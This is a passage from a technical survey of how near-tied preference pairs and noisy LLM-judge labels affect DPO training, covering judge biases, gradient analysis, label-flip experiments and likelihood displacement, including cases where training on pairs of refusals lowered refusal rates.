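| Under 2 points | 306 | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to 5 | 610 | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 | 816 | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 or more | 1,258 | 87.0% | 90.9% |

With 306 pairs, 46.7% is within the range random guessing would produce. A slide's score varied by about three points between runs, so a margin of one or two points is weak evidence that one slide is better. Averaging three runs raised agreement in every row but also moved pairs between rows. The number of pairs with a margin of at least 10 fell from 1,258 to 1,090, as expected if random errors had widened some of the original margins.

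The judge and people disagreed partly because they applied different standards. The judge's rubric gave up to 25 points for how editable a slide was, while people mostly rewarded its appearance. When agents used specialized slide-making tools, people preferred the result in four of five matchups, including two in which the rubric favored the simpler method. Such a difference can decide the label on a close pair. Human preference was not a precise reference either, since two people agreed with each other only 59% of the time.

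Feng and colleagues tested 13 LLM text judges without a reference, showing them each pair of answers in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts. Every judge did worse on the hard set, where all the answers came from one model.

| Judge | Conflicting verdicts, easy set | Conflicting verdicts, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.1% | 57.3% |
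| Two different people (sample) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The best judge was more consistent with itself than two people were with each other. But consistency is easier to achieve than accuracy, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent. The judges tested were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A judge's criteria may also shift from pair to pair. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write one set of criteria for each question and reuse it for every pair of answers, conflicting verdicts fell by 16.1%.

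### Forced choices and tied scores

An LLM judge can label a pair by naming the better response or by scoring each one separately, and the two methods often disagree on close pairs. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its direct verdicts on 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones. For Gemini-2.5-Pro, agreement fell from 68.5% to 32.5%. Tied scores probably explain part of the disagreement.

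In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score two responses to each of 29 tasks and also choose the better one, repeating each method 50 times. The two responses were deliberately close in quality and averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Their mean scores differed by 0.19 points under one judge and 0.36 under the other. Yet when the judges had to choose, only 4–6% of trials on the typical task went against the majority verdict, though this share exceeded 20% on about a quarter of tasks.

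Yagubyan concludes that forced choices exaggerate differences that barely exist. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the scores were too close to the top of the scale to show real differences. The experiment had no reference labels, so it cannot show which explanation is correct. Landesberg found that direct verdicts were usually right on pairs with tied scores, which suggests that at least some of the hidden differences are real.

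Letting an LLM judge declare a tie only partly stops it from picking winners on close pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested a Chatbot Arena judge prompt that allows ties on pairs that most annotators had called ties, and the judge still picked a winner on 42.6% of them in MultiPref and 51.9% in HelpSteer2. On MultiPref pairs where annotators favored opposite responses, it picked a winner 73.8% of the time, about as often as when they agreed (73.1%).

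Developers can get more information from a language model judge's score with little extra computation. Before the judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one, and developers normally record only the most likely. Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. Both receive a 7, but weighting each score by its probability gives 7.4 and 6.6, which breaks the tie.

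Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared a judge's most likely score with its probability-weighted average score on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with known winners. On a scale of 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the better response had the higher average in 72% of those. For Llama-3.1-8B, 35% of pairs tied, and the better response had the higher average in 69% of them.

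The benchmark gives half credit for a tie, so breaking GPT-4o's ties with 72% accuracy should add about 3.7 points. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%. For Llama, the expected gain by the same calculation was 6.7 points, and the actual gain was 7.1. Almost all the benefit therefore came from breaking ties. Using a finer scale did not eliminate ties, as GPT-4o still tied on 20% of pairs with scores from 1 to 99.

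Asking the judge to write an explanation before scoring made its averaged scores less accurate, because the explanation usually left only one likely score. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7% for Llama and from 88.0% to 87.4% for GPT-4o.

In RewardBench pairs, one response is better than the other. But if two responses are equally good, averaging will still produce a small gap, and the label will depend on whatever slightly shifted the judge's probabilities.

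### Random errors and biases

Random errors weaken what a model learns from a dataset, but they don't consistently favor one kind of answer, such as longer ones, as a bias does. One can tell the two apart by changing something irrelevant to quality and checking whether the verdict changes with it.

The easiest way to test a judge's consistency is to swap the order of the two responses. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), Shaik, Villuri and Doboli gave four small open-weight judges 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with a reference label for each pair. Swapping the responses changed the verdict on 31–50% of pairs, depending on the judge. In a separate check on 100 pairs, swapping changed 19–47 verdicts, while repeating the same order changed none. This is expected because the judges always output their most likely word, but it means that repeated calls in one order cannot reveal this bias.

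When a judge's verdict changed with the order of the responses, its original verdict matched the reference 47–51% of the time, compared with 60–69% for stable verdicts. The first figure has to be near 50% on average if the order is random, because exactly one of two opposite verdicts is right. Judging in both orders can therefore identify labels that are no more accurate than a coin flip, but it does not make the remaining labels reliable, since the judges were wrong on roughly a third of them.

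A judge's confidence is a poor substitute for a second call with the responses in the opposite order. Shaik and colleagues tried to predict which verdicts would change with the order, using how strongly the judge favored one verdict over the other. Their method rated an order-sensitive pair as more likely to change than a stable one 74% of the time for Qwen3-8B, but only 52% for Llama-3.1-8B. Chance is 50% for both.

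Yagubyan also reports a position bias, based on response "A" winning 21 of 29 tasks with GPT-4o-mini. But the paper uses "A" to mean both the response shown first and one fixed response whose position was random, so some of those wins may reflect a preference for the response itself rather than its position.

Position bias is fairly harmless in training if the developer randomizes the order in which the judge reads the responses. DPO doesn't use that order, so the bias acts as random label noise. But if a pipeline always lists one model's responses first, the bias becomes a preference for that model's style, which DPO can learn.

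Zhang and colleagues examined samples of pairs on which annotators disagreed and recorded the apparent reasons, often more than one per pair. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. The corresponding figures were 20% and 32% for formatting, 20% and 22% for unclear prompts, and only 14% and 24% for factual errors and garbled output. Most of these disagreements look like differences in taste, with some annotators wanting more detail and others less. Using many annotators averages over such tastes, while using a single judge applies that judge's taste to the whole dataset.

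LLM judges consistently favor certain kinds of response on pairs that divide people. Zhang and colleagues looked at MultiPref prompts designed to test for harmful answers, where annotators disagreed. When one response complied and the other refused, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When both refused, it favored the one that suggested professional help, by 77% to 12%. Responses that only said the model couldn't help lost 71% of the time. On unclear prompts, a judge gave responses that covered several interpretations an average of 8.48 out of 10, and requests for clarification 6.94. A developer might reasonably want a model to refuse briefly or ask what the user meant, but labels from this judge would train it to do otherwise.

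A bias toward one kind of response can also make evaluators misjudge pairs on which users have a clear preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, automatic evaluators chose personalized responses much more often than the users did. On pairs where users called one response much better, an LLM judge matched their choice only 59.6% of the time and recent Skywork reward models 58.8%, while a reward model trained on other users' choices reached 72.8%.

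The evidence on length is less direct. Frick and colleagues collected pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, on which a baseline that favored longer answers was right 46% of the time overall and 31% of the time on coding problems. A judge that picked the longer answer when unsure would do worse on such pairs than one that guessed at random.

A small bias affects a judge's choice most when the two responses are close in quality. Suppose longer responses are no better than shorter ones on average, but a judge adds 0.25 points to the longer response in each pair. With a random error of 0.5 in each score, as in the earlier examples, the longer response wins 64% of the time when the two are equally good. When the true gap is 2 points, the added 0.25 rarely changes which response wins, so the longer one wins about half the time.

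The recorded gap already includes the bonus, so sorting pairs by it gives quite different figures. These figures assume the same spread of true gaps as before.

| Recorded gap | Label favors the longer response | Longer response is actually better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 42% |
| 1 | 58% | 50% |
| 2 | 66% | 65% |

Among the closest pairs, the labels pick the longer and shorter responses about equally often, but they pick the longer one 12 percentage points more often than they should. If length adds a quarter of a point to the score, a longer response that wins by 0.1 would have lost without that bonus, so it is more likely to be the worse one. At a gap of 2, the labels heavily favor longer responses but are nearly all correct, since the bonus helps a longer response reach a wide gap when it is also the better one.

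How often the longer response wins therefore doesn't show where length bias causes wrong labels. A gap threshold can also strengthen the link between length and winning. In this example, the longer response wins 58% of all pairs, 64% of those with a recorded gap of at least 1, and 70% of those with a gap of at least 2. The threshold removes many wrong labels, but a model trained with DPO can learn to write longer answers from correct labels too.

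## What a near-tie contributes to the DPO gradient

The harm from a wrong or biased label depends on how far the label moves the model. In DPO, this movement depends on the pair's implicit margin and on how its two responses differ.

### The first update

The derivative of a pair's loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, with respect to its implicit margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Since the reference model is frozen, the chain rule gives

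$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The bracket sets the direction of the step, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the pair's weight. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which the log-probability ratio is a weighted sum of a response's features. In that model, each step is proportional to the weight times the difference between the two responses' features. Two café names with no words in common can therefore produce a larger step than two solutions that differ by one digit, even though only the solutions have a clear winner.

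Every implicit margin starts at zero, so every pair starts with a weight of $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. What differs between a close pair and a clear one is how reliable the push is. Suppose a label favors response 1 with probability $p$, and let $m$ now be the implicit margin of response 1 over response 2. A label for response 1 pushes $m$ up by an amount proportional to $1-\sigma(m)$, and a label for response 2 pushes it down by $\sigma(m)$. The average pull is

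$$p\,(1-\sigma(m)) - (1-p)\,\sigma(m) = p - \sigma(m)$$

The two possible pulls differ by 1 at any margin $m$, so the variance of the pull is always $p(1-p)$. At $m = 0$, the signal-to-noise ratio is $|p - \tfrac12| / \sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Chance that the label favors response 1 | Average pull | Standard deviation | Signal-to-noise ratio | Pairs needed to match one 95% pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.45 | 0.22 | 2.06 | 1 |
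| 75% | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 13 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | about 420 |

The last column follows because averaging $n$ independent pulls multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{n}$. It assumes that all the pairs affect the same habit, such as using bullet points.

*Rethinking Efficiency in Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), which uses DPO to train models that plan routes, gives the mean and variance of a label as functions of the true gap. For a Bradley-Terry reward gap of $g$ and labels of $\pm 1$, the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is $\sinh(g/2)$. This is about $g/2$ when the gap is small, so halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed for the average label to have the same signal-to-noise ratio.

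Close pairs can also obscure the signal from clear ones in the same batch. In a batch of 32 pairs with $p = 0.95$ and 32 with $p = 0.55$, all affecting the same habit, the close pairs supply 10% of the average push and 84% of its variance. Removing them raises the batch's signal-to-noise ratio from 5.2 to 11.7.

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports gradient measurements from one epoch of DPO on UltraFeedback. The variance of the gradient's length was 1.7 to 2.0 times as high among pairs with hard comparisons as among those with easy ones. For hard prompts compared with easy prompts, the ratio was 2.7 to 3.2. But gradient length is a poor measure of label noise early in training, because reversing a label at a margin of zero reverses the gradient without changing its length. The extra variance must have another source, such as differences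 in the text or, later in the run, in the weights DPO gives each pair.

### How the weights change during training

If a pair kept receiving fresh labels, the average pull $p - \sigma(m)$ would vanish at

$$m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This best margin is 2.94 for a 95% pair, 0.20 for a 55% pair and zero for an evenly split one. Chen and colleagues point out that an ideal DPO model would therefore keep the reference model's odds between two tied responses. (Their formula for the margin contains an extra factor of $\beta$, which makes no difference for a tie.)

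With a single hard label, the pull is $\sigma(-m)$, which weakens as the margin grows but stays positive. If a model trained on one pair alone, moving the margin from 3 to 6 would take about 17 times as long as moving it from 0 to 3.

Treating the preference probability $p$ as 1 adds $1-p$ to the correct pull, an error of 0.05 for a 95% pair and 0.45 for a 55% pair. Direct Nash Optimization, a method that trains a model against its own earlier versions, starts from a loss whose target is $p$. Its practical version uses the ordinary DPO loss and accepts only pairs with a large rating gap. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that the method filters pairs this way because the DPO loss approximates the original loss only when the target is close to 1.

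A pair's weight also depends on whether its label fits what the model has learned. At $m = +3$, the model favors the chosen response and the weight is 0.05. At $m = -3$, it favors the rejected one and the weight is 0.95, about 20 times as large. The larger weight is useful when the label is right and the model is wrong, but it concentrates training on the mistake when the label is wrong, as *ROPO* (2024) points out. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) raises the same concern and adds that DPO also makes strong updates when both responses are improbable.

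This amplification mostly affects flipped labels on clear pairs. When a model has correctly learned a near-tie in which one response is preferred 55% of the time, the margin is about 0.2, so a label favoring the better response gets a weight of 0.45 and a label favoring the worse one gets 0.55. Near-ties gain relative influence because the weights of correctly labeled clear pairs shrink. Once such a pair's margin reaches 3, a near-tie has about ten times its weight.

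Chen and colleagues' training curves show this pattern. They trained a 7-billion-parameter translation model on Chinese-English pairs, first with clear pairs only and then with an equal number of ties added. With clear pairs only, the margins grew, the weights fell and learning settled after about 500 batches. With ties added, the tied pairs' margins barely moved, the weights stayed high, and the clear pairs' margins grew much less.

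The effect carried over to pairs outside the training data. With $\beta = 0.1$, the average margin on held-out clear pairs was 8.2 after training on clear pairs alone and 2.4 after training on clear pairs and ties. On held-out ties, the standard deviation of the margins fell from 13.2 to 4.8. The model trained only on clear pairs had strong preferences between responses of nearly equal quality, and adding ties weakened those preferences.

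### Parameter shrinkage

Deng and colleagues explain in general terms why noise makes margins smaller. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features with weights $\omega^*$. A pair's true gap is then $u = \langle \Delta\phi, \omega^* \rangle$, where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' features. An outside error $\zeta$ changes the probability that the better response wins from $\sigma(u)$ to $\sigma(u + \zeta)$. The weights $\omega$ that fit these labels best satisfy a condition that simplifies to

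$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\sigma(u+\zeta) - \sigma(\langle \Delta\phi, \omega\rangle)\big)\,\Delta\phi\big] = 0$$

Above zero, the sigmoid flattens as its input grows, so an error that narrows the gap lowers the win probability more than an equal error that widens the gap raises it. On average, the better response therefore wins with probability less than $\sigma(u)$, and smaller weights fit the labels better. With infinite noise, every label is a coin flip and $\omega = 0$ is a good fit.

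The proof assumes that the error is small compared with the gap, so that $u + \zeta$ stays positive. That fails for near-ties, where an error often pushes the sum below zero and the sigmoid curves the other way. The conclusion still holds if the noise is symmetric. Pairing each error $+z$ with an equally likely error $-z$ gives

$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(u+z) + \sigma(u-z)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \frac{\sinh u}{\cosh u + \cosh z}$$

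Without noise, $\cosh z = 1$. For every positive $u$, however small, any error makes the denominator larger, which moves the win probability toward one half but never past it. If the error is $+2$ or $-2$ with equal probability, the best margin falls to 1.83 for a pair with a true gap of 3, and to 0.08 for a pair with a true gap of 0.2. The clear pair loses more in absolute terms, but the near-tie loses a larger share of its margin (58% against 39%).

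The derivation also assumes that each label is a random draw from $\sigma(u+\zeta)$, but most pipelines always label the higher-scoring response as preferred. If those scores had no error and depended on the same features as the model, larger weights would always fit better and there would be no finite optimum. Noise in the scores makes the best weights finite, and more noise makes them smaller, but the weights have no true value to shrink from.

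Changing $\beta$ can undo part of this shrinkage. The labels determine the best margin $m^*$, and the corresponding difference in log-probability ratios is $m^*/\beta$. If noise halved every best margin, halving $\beta$ would restore every difference. In the example above, though, noise shrinks the two margins by different factors, so a $\beta$ that fully restored the clear pair's difference would leave the near-tie's at about 70% of its noise-free value.

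A smaller $\beta$ enlarges the model's mistakes along with everything else it has learned. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, separated errors in the length of the fitted weights from errors in their direction, using simulations where they knew the true weights. With clean labels, the weights fitted by ordinary DPO had an average relative error of 0.16 and pointed 9 degrees away from the true direction. Flipping 10–40% of labels at random raised these figures to 0.63 and 22 degrees. A loss corrected for the flip rate rescaled the weights, which cut the relative error to 0.41 but left the angle at 22 degrees.

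Chen and colleagues' results also support this. They trained models with a range of $\beta$ values and compared their performance at different levels of KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. If ties had only rescaled the learned preferences, some value of $\beta$ should have restored the performance achieved without them. Instead, the models trained with ties did worse at nearly every level of divergence.

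A clear pair's label is almost always right whether the true gap is 5 or 50, so it helps determine the direction of the weights but not their length. Luo and colleagues point out that only the mix of wins and losses on close pairs shows how large the gaps are. Without close pairs, little in the data keeps the margins from growing, which fits the average margin of 8.2 in Chen and colleagues' experiment. But extra errors on close pairs look just like ordinary disagreement, so they make the gaps appear smaller than they are.

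### The cost of choosing between equals

An arbitrary label on a tie can do harm because responses share parameters in a language model. Raising the probability of "The Second Anchor" over "Dry Dock" also changes the probability of other names that begin with "The", and perhaps of longer names in general. If each response had its own parameters, the label would be harmless, since the model would only come to favor one of two equally good responses.

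Part of this is random drift. Suppose 10,000 evenly split pairs compare responses with and without bullet points. At a margin of zero, each label pushes by $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, so the pushes sum to zero on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If 95% of the labels favored the same side, the pushes would instead add up to about 4,500. Drift in a common habit is therefore small compared with the signal in a large dataset. It also partly corrects itself, because once the model favors bullet points, labels against them get more weight in the gradient. Drift matters more for habits that few pairs address. With ten ties and ten 95% pairs, its standard deviation is about a third of the signal.

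Training on a near-tie also moves the model away from the reference model without improving its answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of only 0.2 changes the odds between two responses by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the two café names started out equally likely, one would now account for 88% of the times either appears. This makes the answers less varied, and the objective behind DPO penalizes the change.

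In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding ties kept models closer to the reference overall because the ties limited the learning of clear preferences. Some of the divergence that remained may still have come from fitting arbitrary choices, since these models gained less than the others for the same amount of divergence.

Judge bias may do the most harm, because it doesn't average out. In the earlier example, a judge with a quarter-point bonus for length picked the longer of two equally good responses 64% of the time. Across 10,000 such pairs, the pushes toward length would add up to 1,400, with a standard deviation of only 48. With unbiased labels, the total would typically be about 50 in either direction. A model can therefore learn a strong habit from labels that are individually close to arbitrary.

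### Batch size, learning rate and repeated epochs

A larger batch makes each step more reliable and smooths the loss curve. If every pair in a batch bore on the same habit and had a 55% chance of being labeled correctly, a batch of 64 would push the model in the right direction about 79% of the time, and a batch of 512 about 99% of the time. But the larger batch takes one-eighth as many steps per pass through the data. At the same learning rate, the model moves less in total, and the signal-to-noise ratio over the whole pass stays about the same because the larger batch adds no information about which labels are right.

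The learning rate multiplies the useful and random parts of a step equally. With a steady supply of fresh labels, a margin would fluctuate around its best value with a variance roughly proportional to the learning rate. A lower rate therefore averages over more labels, but it also slows learning from clear pairs.

In the first epoch, errors on different pairs partly cancel. Later epochs repeat the same labels, so the model can memorize individual labels, including the arbitrary ones, and each hard label keeps pushing its own pair's margin upward. Wrong labels that the model did not fit in the first epoch also get more weight in later epochs than the labels it has already fitted.

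Noise averages out less in small datasets. *ALLaM* (Bari, Alnumay et al., 2024), a report on a family of Arabic and English models, describes early DPO experiments on small datasets in which noise in 0.1% of the samples was enough to reduce quality. In other early runs on partly unchecked data, a few noisy samples produced models that repeated themselves or wrote incoherent text. The noise included low-quality chosen responses as well as wrong labels. Learning to write a bad response harms a model more than learning to write one slightly worse than the alternative, so these failures are probably weak evidence about near-ties.

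Bari and colleagues trained their final models on 245,000 human-reviewed samples for a single epoch, with batches of 512 and a peak learning rate of $9 \times 10^{-7}$. Because they combined these precautions, we cannot tell which of them mattered.

### Plain DPO with randomly flipped labels

Luo and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect ordinary DPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs after flipping 0–30% of the labels at random, with three runs at each rate. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained for two epochs on the unflipped labels. After two epochs, ordinary DPO's win rate was 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%, where 50% would mean no harm.

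Much of this drop looks like lost training progress. Early in training, flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels multiplies the average push by $1 - 2\varepsilon$, because each flipped label cancels a correct one. At a flip rate of 30%, two epochs give about as much net push as 0.8 epochs on the original labels. The table sorts Luo and colleagues' results by net push.

| Epochs | Labels flipped | Net push, in clean epochs | Win rate | Accuracy on clean test pairs |
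|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 26.4% | 65.9% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.6 | 30.1% | 65.7% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.8 | 33.6% | 65.5% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 34.5% | 65.3% |
| 1 | none | 1.0 | 37.8% | 64.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2 | 41.7% | 64.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.6 | 45.9% | 65.5% |
| 2 | none | 2.0 | 50.0% | 66.7% |

The win rate rises steadily with net push, and the two runs at 0.8 differ by only 0.9 points. The match is rough because the learning rate changes over a run, but it suggests that random flips mainly slowed training. The accuracy column is consistent with this, since the model ranked clean test pairs about equally well at every flip rate. The column also shows a sign of memorization, because the second epoch raised accuracy by 2 points on the original labels but left it unchanged or slightly lower on the flipped ones.

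These results are an imperfect guide to near-ties because random flips hit clear pairs as often as close ones, and a flip does more damage to a clear pair. At the first update, a flip changes the average pull nine times as much on a 95% pair as on a 55% pair. The difference widens as the model learns, because a flipped clear pair gains weight while a flipped near-tie gains hardly any.

The earlier score-noise example shows how much this matters across a whole dataset. About 20% of its labels are wrong, mostly on close pairs. If each pair's true gap counts as positive when its label is right and negative when it is wrong, the average is 0.80 points with perfect labels. The judge's errors lower it to 0.65, while random flips at the same rate lower it to 0.49, so random flips remove about twice as much of the signal.

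Cho and colleagues tested ties more directly when they evaluated PLC-DPO, replacing up to 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose scores were exactly equal. As the share of ties rose from zero to 30%, PLC-DPO's lead over plain DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. Plain DPO evidently handled the ties worse, but the lead does not measure how far DPO itself declined. Replacing pairs also removed some informative ones, so part of any decline could come from the loss of useful data.

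Random flips can also understate the harm from label noise, because they favor no particular kind of answer. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with a skewed feature distribution, plain DPO's fitted weights were 34 degrees from the true direction when flips depended on an irrelevant feature, compared with 22 degrees when flips were random. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's preference data with either random flips or flips that favored shorter responses. Once the length-based flips reached 20%, a loss designed to resist noisy labels did worse than plain DPO.

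## When the two responses are also nearly the same text

DPO can lower the probability of a chosen response even when the pair is labeled correctly. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it falls whenever the rejected response's log-probability drops by more than the chosen one's. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability drops from −10 to −12 and the rejected one's from −11 to −20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit margin rises by 0.7, but the model becomes about seven times less likely to generate the chosen response. The probability that both responses lose goes to responses outside the pair.

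Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. By 2026, the effect was well established. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on it, describes a stronger form in which the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fall toward zero, and looks for versions of the loss that prevent it.

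The link between similar text and chosen responses losing probability goes back to Pal and colleagues' 2024 paper on the Smaug models. They saw this loss in datasets where the two responses had a small edit distance, meaning that only a few insertions, deletions or replacements turn one into the other.

### How the two updates interfere

Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what one small DPO step does to each response:

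$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

Here $C$ is the learning rate times $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The squared length is the direct effect of pushing a response's probability up or down. The dot product is the effect of pushing the other response's probability, which is large when the same parameters control both. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

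The chosen response loses probability when $g_w \cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2$. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, so the rejected response's gradient, $g_l$, must be longer than the chosen response's, $g_w$. If the two gradients nearly match in direction and length, the step $g_w - g_l$ nearly vanishes and neither response's probability changes much. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was longer. When they trained Mistral-7B on the TL;DR summarization dataset, both log-probabilities tended to fall.

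In these formulas, reversing the label reverses both changes, so if one label makes both responses less probable, the opposite label makes both more probable. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) offers a reason why decreases are more common. The logarithm is steeper at low probabilities, so the rejected response influences the loss more as it becomes less probable. This explanation applies whether or not the two responses are similar.

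### Two answers that differ in one token

In the earlier shop example, where 172 pens are left, the chosen answer might be "This leaves 172 pens on the shop shelves" and the rejected one might be the same sentence with 162 instead. Yuan and colleagues analyze such a pair in a simplified model that directly adjusts the scores of possible next words. They split the answer into three parts.

Before the number, the two answers have the same words in the same context, so the upward and downward pushes cancel. At the number itself, DPO raises the probability of 172 and lowers that of 162. After it, DPO pushes the probability of "pens" up following 172 and down following 162. A model represents these two contexts almost identically, so the two pushes oppose each other. The downward push is stronger if "pens" was less probable after the wrong number, because a less probable word has a larger gradient.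 Yuan and colleagues assume that "pens" was less probable there, as Pal and colleagues had done.

Suppose the model gives 172 a probability of 0.98 and 162 a probability of 0.01. Suppose also that each of the five words after the number has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen answer and 0.8 in the rejected one, and that a single alternative word has the remaining probability. The changes in log-probability, in units of the step size, are as follows.

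| Part of the answer | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before the number | 0 | 0 |
| The number | +0.03 | −1.97 |
| The five words after it | −0.10 | −0.20 |
| Whole answer | −0.07 | −2.17 |

The margin grows by 2.10 while the correct answer becomes less probable. If the model had been less sure of the number, with 0.6 on 172 and 0.3 on 162, the number would have contributed +0.70 and the correct answer would have gained overall. Displacement is thus more likely on pairs the model already gets right, where the chosen response has little left to gain. (The paper's formula for the change at the number has a sign error, but the direction is the same.)

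Yuan and colleagues tested the analysis by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response gained probability when the two responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", lost some when both ended in "sentiment", and lost more when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients of the contrasting words pointed in opposing directions, while those of some shared words were almost parallel. But the chosen responses with these endings lost probability without the measured gradients meeting the condition above. The researchers suspect that the one-step approximation was too loose.

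### How probability can move to the opposite meaning

Razin and colleagues found that displacement can occur even with one-word answers. They used prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement, trained each model to give the chosen word, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The chosen word's probability dropped by at least 0.21 in every run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. The size of the drop did not indicate how harmful it was, since Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 when it was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", but the lost probability moved mostly to variants such as "yes".

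This seems to contradict a theorem by Yuan and colleagues that a chosen single-token response always gains probability. Their theorem assumes that training changes only the model's last layer. Real training also changes the hidden state, the vector that the last layer takes as input. The last layer scores each word by taking the dot product of the hidden state with that word's vector, and DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's.

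Suppose these vectors have two coordinates, the first for agreement and the second for mildness. Let "No" be (−3, 1), "Never" (−4, −1) and "Yes" (3, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 2). A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −6, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +5. The step favors "Yes" because the subtraction cancels most of the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share.

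For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the same analysis, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states the model uses to predict each token of the chosen and rejected responses, then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with hidden states in place of gradients. A higher score should mean more displacement.

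To check, Razin and colleagues ranked UltraFeedback pairs by CHES, took 512 pairs at each of five points in the ranking, and trained separate models on each group. In every model, the higher the group's CHES, the more log-probability its chosen responses lost. In the low-scoring groups, the chosen responses gained log-probability. Grouping by edit distance showed no such pattern, and chosen responses gained probability in almost every group. How the model represents the responses is therefore what matters, and the idea that similar wording causes displacement needs revising.

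Length explains some of CHES's success. Dot products between hidden states are nearly always positive, so a longer rejected response raises the score, and in high-scoring pairs the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one. Two essays of very different lengths can therefore score high without being similar in the ordinary sense.

### Pairs of refusals

The best evidence that near-ties cause harmful displacement comes from an experiment on refusals. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt and used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not, with refusals preferred. In more than 70% of pairs, both responses were refusals. The judge rated these pairs as tied, and a reward model picked the winner.

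DPO on these pairs was meant to increase refusals, but the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's rankings did not cause the drop. Random labels between two refusals also do not consistently favor compliance. A plausible explanation is that training made the refusal labeled "rejected" less probable, which lowered the probability of the other refusal too.

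Training only on pairs of non-refusals also lowered the refusal rate. This does not quite fit the account above, because displacement away from two compliant answers could be expected to leave more probability for refusals. The theory does not determine where the lost probability goes in general.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% also raised it, but the rate fell again beyond that. The filter reduced displacement, and it also increased the share of labels that trained the model to refuse, because pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal tended to have lower scores.

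### A small score gap does not mean similar text

Two refusals are both tied and similar, but pairs often have only one of these properties, as with the café names and the pen solutions. Some methods nonetheless assume that the two are linked. *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) sets a tighter cap on the difference in reward between two responses when they are more similar. For the pen solutions, this would shrink a difference that should be large.

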